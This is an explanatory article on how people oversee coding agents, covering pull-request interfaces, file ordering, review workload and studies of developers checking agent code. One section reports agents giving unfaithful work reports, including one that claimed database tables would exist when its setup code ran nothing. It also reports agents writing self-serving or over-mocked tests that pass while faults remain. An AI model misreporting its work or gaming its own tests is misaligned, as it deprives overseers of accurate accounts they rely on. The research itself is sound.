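# Interfaces for human oversight of coding agents: showing intermediate work and collecting feedback on large repositories

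## What coding agents produce and what a person can oversee

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read, edit and test code to reach a goal. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are examples. Earlier coding assistants mostly completed the line or block a programmer was typing. A programmer can give an agent a whole job, such as tracking down a bug or building a feature, and come back later for the result.

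Coding agents often produce more code than anyone wants to read, and somebody still has to decide whether to use it. Human oversight here means following the agent's work closely enough to judge it, and being able to correct or stop it. A person does this through an interface, such as a web page of changed lines, a map of the project, or a question that appears partway through the job. The design of that interface greatly affects what the person notices and what they can do about it.

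### One run, from request to pull request

In an invented example, a small company sells a web application in which customers store documents, and every customer so far has a personal account. A developer gives a coding agent one instruction, to add a paid team plan. The agent changes 6,000 lines across 60 files before it stops.

The agent starts from the repository, the full set of files that make up a software project, with their history. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a large repository the agent has to search for the files that matter. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, break the loop into four steps:

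1. A program around the model, the harness, sends it the task description and a list of the tools it may use.
2. The model replies. The harness scans the reply for tool calls (open this file, run these tests) and for a sign that the task is complete.
3. The harness carries out the calls. Depending on the settings, it asks the user for permission before sensitive ones, such as a command typed into the computer's terminal.
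4. If the task is not complete, the harness adds the reply and the tools' results to the conversation and queries the model again.

For the team plan, the agent spends the first turns of the loop mostly reading, looking for the code that handles accounts and payments. Then it adds a database table for teams, an invitation email and a settings page, and changes billing. It runs the project's tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as expected. Some fail, the error messages go back into the conversation, and the agent edits again. When the tests pass, it reports that it has finished.

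Intermediate output is anything an agent produces before its final code, such as a plan, a partial edit, a test result or a screenshot of a new settings page. The trajectory, which some papers call a trace, is the record of the whole run, including the agent's stated reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

The developer usually looks at much less than this. A diff shows the lines added and removed between two versions of the code. Many agents can save their changes to the repository's history (a "commit") and open a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that others can review before it joins the shared code. For the team plan, the pull request contains a diff of 60 files and the agent's description. The searches, failed tests and abandoned edits are in the trajectory but not in the diff.

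Now suppose the team plan has two faults. The instruction didn't say whether the company charges per team or per member, and the agent picked per member without asking. Also, one check on who may open a document still lets in people the team has removed. Every test passes anyway, because the agent also wrote the new tests and none of them covers a removed member. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for building coding agents around their users, describe this as a general weakness of testing. When an agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. The user has to check both the code and whether the tests capture what they wanted.

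### How much agents do, and how long they work alone

Agents now draft a large share of proposed code changes. GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's first draft, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was more than 40% of the site's pull requests that month, up from 17% in March. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share is probably higher. The count doesn't measure how much people rewrote the drafts or whether the software was any good.

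Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces that agents leave, such as configuration files and commits that name an agent as co-author. They estimated that between 22% and 29% of the projects had adopted a coding agent as of February 2026. Users can turn off many of these traces, so the search could have missed some projects. The share has very likely risen since February, because GitHub's figures rose sharply around June.

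Agents' changes also tend to be bigger. Rojas (2026) reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that about 87% of agent-started pull requests touch several files, compared with 79% of the others, a modest difference. Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with an agent's help are larger than commits by people alone. Wang and colleagues found that agents' fixes on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, are consistently longer than the reference solutions, even where the success rate is high.

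How long agents can work without help is harder to determine, partly because the best-known measure is easy to misread. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes "time horizons". It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty in human hours, not how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

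METR's original plot showed the length of task that the best models could complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that take people far longer and reported that capabilities were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The trend seems more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in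 either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another.

An agent with a horizon of many hours cannot necessarily be left alone with every job of that length. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most real work depends on knowledge that the people on a project never wrote down. Even within METR's own tasks, length does not reliably predict whether a model will succeed at a particular task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR also asked newer models to design new AI evaluations, which requires judgement, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported.

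In records of real use, agents handle shorter tasks. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers delegated without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports these figures and notes that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so researchers may simply have got better at choosing what to delegate. Success also varied widely by type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported a 75% failure rate on complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model.

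*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) focuses on this gap. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths implied by benchmarks are 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times longer than those in Google's. Naam got the benchmark figures by converting a general capability score into METR's units, so the exact multiples deserve little weight, but the direction seems right.

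OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. This may be the most useful figure for oversight, because it shows that people were already steering long runs and that a good part of the success depended on it.

By October, OpenAI's researchers averaged 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays of running time each per day, and more than two thirds of them had daily peaks of at least four agents working in parallel. That is about 45 hours of agent activity per researcher per day, so someone who spent eight hours only watching would see less than a fifth of it. OpenAI's staff are unusually heavy users, but ordinary customers also hand over long jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimated that by May, 70.2% of a sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request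 that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% had made one that would take more than eight hours. A language model made those estimates, and they cover what people asked for, whether or not the agent delivered it.

### Showing the work and carrying judgement back

AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising work that a person cannot fully check. Sometimes the obstacle is skill, as when the company's founder cannot read code. For the team plan it is mostly volume. The developer could understand any single line, but reading the whole diff at ten seconds a line would take nearly 17 hours. Methods of scalable oversight try to reach a reliable verdict with much less human effort, for example by splitting the work into parts that a person can judge, having other AI systems help with the checking, or asking the person only what they are well placed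 to answer. To be scalable, a method should keep working as the systems grow more capable and produce more. Each shortcut also requires trust in something else. If the developer relies on an AI-written summary to choose which ten files to read, an error in the summary becomes an error in the oversight.

An oversight interface therefore has to show the agent's work in a form that a person can judge, and carry that judgement back to the agent. An interface can do one of these well and the other badly. A clear map of the 60 files is of limited use if the developer can only approve or reject the work. A chat box accepts any correction, but a developer who hasn't spotted the fault with removed members can't use it to correct that fault. To show the work, many designers use a structured representation, a view that organises agent work by purpose, module, step, decision or risk.

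The timing of an interface matters as much as its form. It can do its two jobs before, during or after a run, and the timing affects how much work a correction takes. Before the run, the developer can answer the pricing question in one sentence. Afterwards, the same answer may mean reworking the billing code, the settings page, the emails and their tests. But the developer may not realise that pricing is a question until they see a payment page, and nobody can find the access fault until the code containing it has been written.

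Wang and colleagues use "task alignment" to mean the match between what the user wants and what the agent has understood. They propose "control points" during a run, where the agent faces a real choice and puts it to the user, so the user can do more than accept or reject a finished plan. They propose measuring "steerability" by intervening at a control point and comparing what the agent then does with what the intervention was meant to achieve. But a control point helps only if somebody is there to answer, and Robbes and colleagues describe how agents tend to run in the background while the developer does something else. An agent that stops for every small choice also uses up most of the time it saved.

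After the run, the question is whether the person can tell good work from bad. Wang and colleagues define verifiability as

$$V = \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{A}(s_H, y^*)]$$

where $s_H$ is the human's verdict on a piece of work, $y^*$ is the correct verdict, $\mathcal{A}$ measures how well the two agree (simple accuracy, for instance), and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many pieces of work. The definition is a sensible start, but it has a hole when agents are good. Suppose an agent's changes are right 95 times in 100. A reviewer who approves everything unread will agree with the correct verdict 95% of the time, and will miss every fault. That is over-reliance, accepting an AI system's output when the evidence at hand does not justify it, and an average of this kind can hide it completely. A study of an oversight interface needs to report separately how many bad changes people caught and how many good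 ones they turned away. It also needs work for which somebody already knows the correct verdict, and on a real 6,000-line change usually nobody does.

Feedback given after a run can still shape later runs. A developer can comment on the pull request and set the agent to work again. Many projects also keep a guidance file, often named AGENTS.md, whose instructions the harness adds to the model's context in later runs. If the developer of the team plan only fixes the faulty check by hand, the agent may well make the same mistake in the next feature. Adding a rule to the guidance file that every access check must cover removed members at least puts that rule in the model's context next time.

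## The pull request page and its flat list of files

The developer of the team plan will most likely judge the agent's work on a pull request page. On GitHub and most similar sites, this page lists the changed files alphabetically by path and shows a diff for each. The reviewer can comment on a changed line or on the change as a whole, then approve the pull request or request changes. A side panel can show the files as a tree of folders, and the reviewer can mark files as viewed. But the list is still flat in the sense that the page doesn't group files by purpose, dependence or risk.

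The format is older than coding agents. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the mailing lists of open-source projects such as Linux and Apache. Formal review in companies had meant a meeting with a trained moderator and a written checklist. Volunteers around the world couldn't meet, so they posted their changes to a list and whoever had time replied. Reviews at Apache were small and frequent. Later web tools, including Google's Mondrian in 2006 and GitHub in 2008, kept this kind of exchange and added comments on individual lines, a way to assign reviewers, and mandatory approval before merging. Reviewers who didn't understand something could ask the person who wrote it.

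For the team plan, path order gives a list like this, with most of the 60 files left out:

- `billing/prices.py`
- `documents/access.py`
- `emails/invitation.html`
- `migrations/add_teams.sql`
- `settings/team_page.html`
- `teams/members.py`
- `tests/test_access.py`

Suppose that when a team removes someone, the code in `teams/members.py` keeps that person's database row and marks it "removed", because the company still has to bill for the days they used. The check in `documents/access.py` tests only whether a row exists, so removed members can still open documents. Neither file looks wrong on its own, and the pull request page shows the check near the top and the membership code dozens of files later, with no link between them.

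Researchers call a fault like this "delocalised" because a reader can see it only by connecting separate pieces of code. In an earlier experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewers' working memory was associated with their success in finding delocalised faults, but only weakly with their success in finding other kinds. Reviewing files in path order demands a lot of working memory.

### Files at the bottom get less attention

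Most reviewers start at the top of the list. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) studied how this affects the files further down, using 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. They excluded comments by bots and counted only the first comment of each discussion, so that a long argument about one line wouldn't inflate the count. Files later in the list received fewer comments. The correlation was modest (−0.203, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking), but the pattern held in a model that accounted for the lines added and deleted, the number of people commenting, and whether the file was a test. Without that last control, the result would mean much less, because tests attract fewer comments and tend to come late in the alphabet.

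Reviewers can comment on a file without finding its faults, so Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change spanning five short Java files in a tool that resembled the usual review page. Without telling the participants, they had planted one bug in each of two files. The corner-case bug denied customers at membership level 2 a discount they should have received. The missing-break bug, an omitted statement that should have ended one branch of the code, doubled the shipping cost for British customers. One group saw the corner-case file first and the missing-break file last, and the other group saw these two files swapped.

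| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The share of participants who found the corner-case bug dropped from 61% to 36% when its file came last, a 64% reduction in the odds. That is a large drop for a list of only five files. Participants also found the missing-break bug less often when its file came last, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35). So position clearly mattered for one of the two bugs, and its effect probably depends on the kind of fault. On average, the first file was on screen for 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09. About three quarters of participants said afterwards that position had not influenced whether they found the bug.

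It is harder to tell how much this harms real projects. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) mined 330,343 merged pull requests from 182 projects. They labelled a file as having a "latent bug" if the next pull request to change it did so in a bug-fixing commit. Among files that people changed again, 56.7% of those listed first and 61.5% of those listed thirtieth got this label. This is weak evidence that reviewers miss more bugs in files further down the list, because the effect is very small by the usual statistical standards and the label is loose. The label depends on words such as "fix" and "error" in commit messages, it applied to more than half of the files, and a later fix may have nothing to do with the earlier change.

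Rahman and colleagues' results on attention are more convincing. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, which compounds to roughly 60% over ten additional files. Files with latent bugs were also slightly more likely to receive a comment. That may only mean that reviewers comment on difficult code, but it is a reason not to take a busy comment thread as proof of a thorough review.

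### Reading 6,000 lines

Fregnan and colleagues didn't set out to measure reading speed, but their screen times give a rough rate. The two files with bugs were about 45 lines long. At 8.58 minutes a file, that is about 315 lines an hour, and at 6.09 minutes it is about 443. For the team plan:

$$\frac{6000}{315} \approx 19 \text{ hours} \qquad\qquad \frac{6000}{443} \approx 13.5 \text{ hours}$$

So a careful reading takes roughly two working days, though the agent may have finished the change in an afternoon. The rate could be too low, because the clock ran for both files when two were on screen. It could also be too high for the team plan, since the experiment's files were short and needed no knowledge of a larger project. Even at this pace, about half of the participants missed each bug.

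Reading every file is also not enough to catch a delocalised fault, because the reviewer has to think about how files affect one another. Sixty files form

$$\binom{60}{2} = \frac{60 \times 59}{2} = 1{,}770$$

pairs. Most of these pairs have nothing to do with each other, but the page doesn't show which ones do. Nobody would go through them one by one. If somebody did, ten seconds a pair would add almost five hours. The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of files: a change of 120 files has 7,140 of them, about four times as many. A reviewer who knows the project well can skip nearly all of these, because they already know that document access depends on membership. Much of that knowledge comes from having written or read the code before, which is what people do less of when agents write it.

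### Changing the order and splitting the change

The easiest fix is to sort the files differently. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman and colleagues, only 10.2% considered alphabetical order optimal, and 57.6% said it made them switch context more. About two thirds wanted an order they could customise, or one that grouped files by dependence. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Bouraffa and colleagues in which 44.6% of reviewers departed from alphabetical order, often to start with the largest diffs, the tests, or the files mentioned in the description. They also cite Bagirov and colleagues, who found that sorting files by the size of the change moved error-prone ones nearer the top.

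That is some evidence that a better file order would help, but most of it concerns what reviewers prefer and where they look. It matters more whether people catch more faults when a tool groups files by dependency or puts risky ones first, and Rahman and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

Any order also has limits. For the team plan, it would certainly be better for an email template to come last than the access check. But even a perfect order of 60 files puts only 59 of the 1,770 possible pairs side by side. If `documents/access.py` is next to `teams/members.py`, it can have only one other neighbour, and the test file and the database table would both be useful there.

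Another fix is to split the change. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a study of 900 review discussions by Pascarella and colleagues, which identified seven things reviewers need to know, including whether a change should be split. Changes that mix several kinds of work are the obvious candidates. The team plan contains a new database table, invitations, billing and access rules, which the agent could deliver as four pull requests of 15 files each. Each would take three to five hours to read at the rates above, and a billing specialist could review the billing part.

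Splitting the pull request doesn't reduce the total reading time, however, and it makes the connections between files harder to see. With four pull requests of 15 files each, 420 pairs of files stay together. The other 1,350 pairs, about three quarters of the total, are split across two pull requests. If the access check and the code for removing members end up in different pull requests, perhaps with different reviewers, the fault is harder to find.

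Rahman and colleagues found a pattern that fits this trade-off. Latent-bug rates were above 60% for pull requests of two or three files, 35.1% for those of ten files, and above 59% for those of more than twenty. They suggest that very small changes leave out context a reviewer needs, while very large ones exhaust the reviewer. This is plausible, but people use small and large pull requests for different work (a small one may be a quick patch to troublesome code, for instance), and this alone could produce part of the pattern. Rahman and colleagues warn against treating ten files as an ideal size, and they say that how to split changes well is an open problem.

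These studies of position, size and order concern human-written code, or project histories that don't separate agents' work from people's. Fregnan and colleagues' findings probably carry over, since readers' attention fades regardless of who wrote the code. The reading rate is less certain to carry over. Estes and colleagues cite an experiment in which reviewers spent longer on code labeled as written by a language model. Reviewers also can't question an agent in person, and the description of its pull request sometimes includes changes that aren't in the diff.

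### How many agent pull requests a person reads

In recent studies of public repositories cited by Estes and colleagues, most agent-written pull requests received no review, and other agents often did the reviews that took place. In one of these studies, about 80% of AI-co-authored pull requests from non-owners merged without an explicit review. When people reject agents' pull requests, size is one of the reasons they give.

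Those figures need a baseline, because a lot of human-written code is also merged unread. Rahman and colleagues began with 939,011 merged pull requests, only 43% of which had any reviewer. In Fregnan and colleagues' older collection, just 12% had drawn a review comment from a person. Agents did not start this practice, but they greatly increase the amount of code merged without review.

It is unclear whether agents have also made reviewers more careless. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports data from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high use of AI. The number of pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3%. However, Faros sells products in this market, and we can't tell from a relative rise how common such merges were to begin with.

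*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. The before-and-after figures alone would have suggested that agents caused the change, but the comparison suggests a wider change in how people review code, whatever its cause.

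The number of reviews is also no longer a reliable measure of human review, because an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on GitHub, according to GitHub figures cited by Osmani.

People inside companies report much more human review of AI-generated code than public repositories show. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed the survey. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. This is compatible with the low rates in public repositories because companies have paid staff and often require an approval.

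But the respondents' description of that reading is not very reassuring:

- 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail.
- 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.
- 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.
- 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny.

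The last figure bears most directly on the flat list, which gives an email template and an access check the same prominence. The percentages deserve some caution because the sponsor profits if readers conclude that human review is failing. The answers are also respondents' own impressions, and people tend to overrate how carefully they read.

### Volume and the quality of drafts

In the same survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) presents evidence that the usual explanation, that agents write more code while people read no faster than before, accounts for only part of the problem.

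They used records from Jellyfish, a company that sells analytics about engineering teams, and compared firms that adopted coding agents at different times with each other and with firms that hadn't adopted them. Their August version covered 718 firms up to March 2026. A revision of 14 November covers 655 firms up to August, according to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The estimated changes after a firm adopted agents were:

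| Measure | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Time in review | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Completed tasks | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |

Reviewers had more work to do on each pull request, which higher volume alone would not explain, since it would mainly lengthen the wait in the queue. In the November version, the active part of a review took 58.5% longer. In the August version, the share of pull requests for which reviewers requested changes nearly doubled, rising by 12 percentage points from a base of 13%.

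Individual pull requests apparently didn't get larger. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article on the August version, reports no significant change in their size. The November figures are consistent with this. If lines rise by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, the average pull request gains about 6% in lines (1.44 / 1.357 ≈ 1.06), far too little to explain reviews that take over 50% longer. The simplest explanation is that the drafts are worse when they're submitted.

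In the LeadDev survey, however, 67% said pull requests had grown. The two samples differ, and people may well remember an occasional 60-file pull request better than the many ordinary ones that make up an average. The measured average is the better guide to the ordinary workload, but the team plan is one of the unusually large changes.

Stricter rules could also explain some of the rise in requested changes. One engineer told Chen and Stratton in an interview that the company had begun requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages.

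*Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) examines pull requests after they were merged, comparing 6,774 by five coding agents with 5,044 by people in the same repositories over the same period. The odds of a follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests. Strict review can't explain this, since it should leave fewer faults to fix. Lax review could, and so could differences in the kinds of task people give to agents. Still, together with Chen and Stratton's figures, the result makes a fairly good case that draft quality is a real part of the burden.

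The reviewers in Chen and Stratton's firms seem to be coping. Woodruff reports that bug reports per developer didn't change significantly after adoption, though review labour rose by an estimated 43.4%. After seeing these numbers, Woodruff withdrew a claim made days earlier that most teams respond to the extra code by approving it unread. But firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and a count of bug reports can miss a serious outage. It would also be hard to keep adding reviewers, because the reviewer already knew the code in 82.8% of reviews, and a firm can't quickly hire people who do.

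The pull request page also has to return the reviewer's feedback to the agent, and this matters more when drafts are poor. Line comments work for a local mistake, such as a missing condition in the access check, but the decision to charge per member is spread across several files, so the developer has no single line to comment on. They can write a general comment instead, and the agent will produce a new diff that may touch dozens of files. Somebody will have to read that too.

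Adding an AI reviewer to the page doesn't seem to reduce the pressure on reviewers much. Kaia Newman and colleagues, in a study with Microsoft affiliations, interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Developers who used AI review said it made their reviews faster and better, but they had as much trouble keeping up with pull requests as those who didn't, according to Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026). The bots took over low-level checks, but the number of pull requests had grown, and more authors submitted code they hadn't read. The remedies that developers rated most helpful all apply before a reviewer opens the page.

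## What developers check before they accept agent code

Developers do more to oversee agents than review the finished change. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, held in July and August 2025, about what they do before, during and after a run. All three authors were at Microsoft, and 12 participants worked at the same company. Most participants were experienced programmers, and 12 used agents every day. They also had generous budgets and early access to new tools, so if they struggled to oversee agents, less experienced people probably struggle more. But interviews record only what people say they do, and agents have improved a lot since that summer.

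### Before, during and after a run

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four forms of oversight work. The order partly reflects their questions, which followed a run from start to finish.

The earliest form of oversight is setting limits and instructions before the agent starts work. One participant kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another maintained a file of basic instructions about the repository and called it "the most important asset". Others used the default settings. Several felt they had little control over the agent whatever they did, partly because they relied on individual prompts and rarely wrote standing instructions.

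Next, the developer and the agent jointly draft a plan and break the job into small pieces. Sometimes the developer writes the crucial lines of code as a guide. Small pieces touch fewer files and leave the agent fewer decisions, which makes the later review easier. For the team plan, the question of whether to charge per team or per member could come up here. But participants found it hard to know how much to specify, because they couldn't always predict what the agent would fail to infer.

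Participants rarely monitored agents during a run, and most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small. On production software, an agent typically finished within about a minute, so there was little to watch. Monitoring was also of limited use because the agent's stated reasons were sometimes confidently wrong and corrections partway through often failed, so one participant would stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. Participants mostly noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Relying on these signs was reasonable for a one-minute task, but it's much riskier for a run of several hours, when the agent can build a lot of code on an early mistake.

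Participants discussed reviewing the agent's code afterwards more than any other form of oversight. How closely they reviewed it varied with the work. One participant read and approved every line of serious production code, while another let the agent "run wild" on demos.

Developers have to review the code again after each correction, because an agent asked to fix one thing may change others. Suppose the developer of the team plan reports the faulty access check, and the agent fixes it by deleting a removed member's database row. This protects the documents, but billing needs that row to charge for the days the person used. The developer may have already approved the billing code, and none of its lines have changed. Some tools reduce the reading by showing only the changes made since the last review, but the developer still has to work out whether those changes affect code they already approved.

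### Four shortcuts in review

Participants managed this workload by trusting the plan, trusting passing tests, skimming, and deferring to the agent on unfamiliar subjects. Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They didn't measure how often the shortcuts led to mistakes, but other studies show weaknesses in each.

**Trusting the plan.** Developers who had worked on a plan with the agent often assumed that the code followed it. One participant checked the plan and the result and said, "I don't care what it does in between." But agents sometimes depart from the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of one agent program using four models. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Nothing enforced the plan, and compliance varied by model. GPT-5 mini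 usually skipped reproducing the bug. Compliance was 13% lower on average on a harder set of problems. These plans were general working procedures, so the results don't show how closely agents follow a detailed design agreed with a developer.

The shortcut also fails when the plan omits an important point. "Only team members can open team documents" is a reasonable line in a plan, but an agent could follow it without considering what happens when somebody leaves the team.

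**Trusting passing tests.** Participants found test results much quicker to review than code, and a pass gave them confidence that the agent had done the job. But a passing test is evidence only about the cases it covers. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) analysed 893 runs of a mid-sized model, Qwen3.6-27B, at the point where the agent's own testing first produced a pass. In about half of the runs, the agent had run the file or module that also held the benchmark's hidden tests, yet 28% of the patches from those runs failed the hidden tests. Stronger models may well do better.

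Maintainers may also reject code that passes its tests. METR (2026) found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing pull requests that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote for SWE-bench Verified. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, so the share that could not have been fixed is smaller.

Some tests don't exercise the part of the program that could fail. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents tend to make heavy use of mocks, which are stand-ins for real parts of a program such as a database. Suppose the agent does write a test for removed members, with a mock that returns no row for them. The access check refuses entry and the test passes. But the real database still has a row for each removed member, marked "removed", so in actual use the check lets them in.

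One participant proposed that people take full responsibility for the tests and treat the code as a black box, which would require them to recognise a bad test. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line that checks whether a function's result is right. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49% of the time, no better than guessing. They were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations didn't improve their accuracy overall. Reviewing only the tests leaves less to read, but these results are a serious problem for that approach.

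Participants skimmed function names, the agent's explanations and its summary of changes for anything odd. This can catch a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it's a poor way to catch a false statement in the summary. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports from real sessions against the agents' records and found that 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Skimming would miss many of these claims because they accompany real work. In one case, an agent added code to set up missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist, but the setup routine discarded every command it was supposed to run. The user found out only by restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

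Some developers defer to the agent on subjects they don't know well. One participant had released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Others trusted the agent on libraries they had never used, and one felt safer when two agents gave similar answers. Deferring is most dangerous on unfamiliar subjects, and also hardest to avoid, because the developer lacks the knowledge to notice a mistake. Agreement between agents helps if their errors are independent, but two agents given the same vague instruction may both overlook removed members.

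Developers who know a project less well may also check agents' code less. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found that peripheral developers, who contribute less to a project than its core team does, were more likely to merge agents' pull requests without running checks.

### An experiment with hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when code looks finished and passes the available checks but is wrong. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when they were busy, when little was at stake, or after the AI had done well several times. Some did this on purpose, while others realised only later that they had been checking less, usually when something went visibly wrong.

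The experiment itself had 36 participants aged 19 to 35. Six rated themselves beginners in Python, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each built six small features with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code came in three versions, in varying order:

- In one task the code was correct and passed the checks.
- In one it had a "silent" defect that the checks missed.
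- In one it had an obvious defect that made the checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem.

Participants' code had to pass the checks before they could hand in a feature. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality and that passing them did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. After the first round, they saw how well their three solutions had done.

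Dissanayake and colleagues compared how well participants thought they had checked the code, what they did to check it, and whether they fixed the defect. The researchers logged prompts, edits, test runs, typing and cursor movements. Smart glasses tracked participants' gaze, and a watch recorded physiological signals. After each task, participants rated their workload, their confidence and how thoroughly they had checked.

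Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Both rounds (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
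| Fixed it by this route | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Fixed it by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Participants relied on the required checks alone in only six of the 71 tasks. In 23, they did further checks that were too general to help much, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up members' charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. No example without a refund could have revealed this, but a single charge with an equal refund would have, because the total should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect in the agent's code but didn't realise what it meant.

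Success depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund problem, but only one fixed code that merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped. The 39% figure therefore depends a lot on which defects the researchers chose and is not a general rate for agent code.

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had missed a defect. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the silent defect. Average confidence barely changed after they saw their first-round results (4.17, then 4.09), although they fixed more defects in the second round. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the code were more informative. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on average for the one they fixed.

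Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went to repairing the defect, so this doesn't show that another five minutes would have helped participants catch the defects they missed. In successful tasks, participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Gaze and physiological signals did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

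Participants with more Python skill fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though the beginner and advanced groups were tiny. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so using agents regularly may not teach people to check agent code well.

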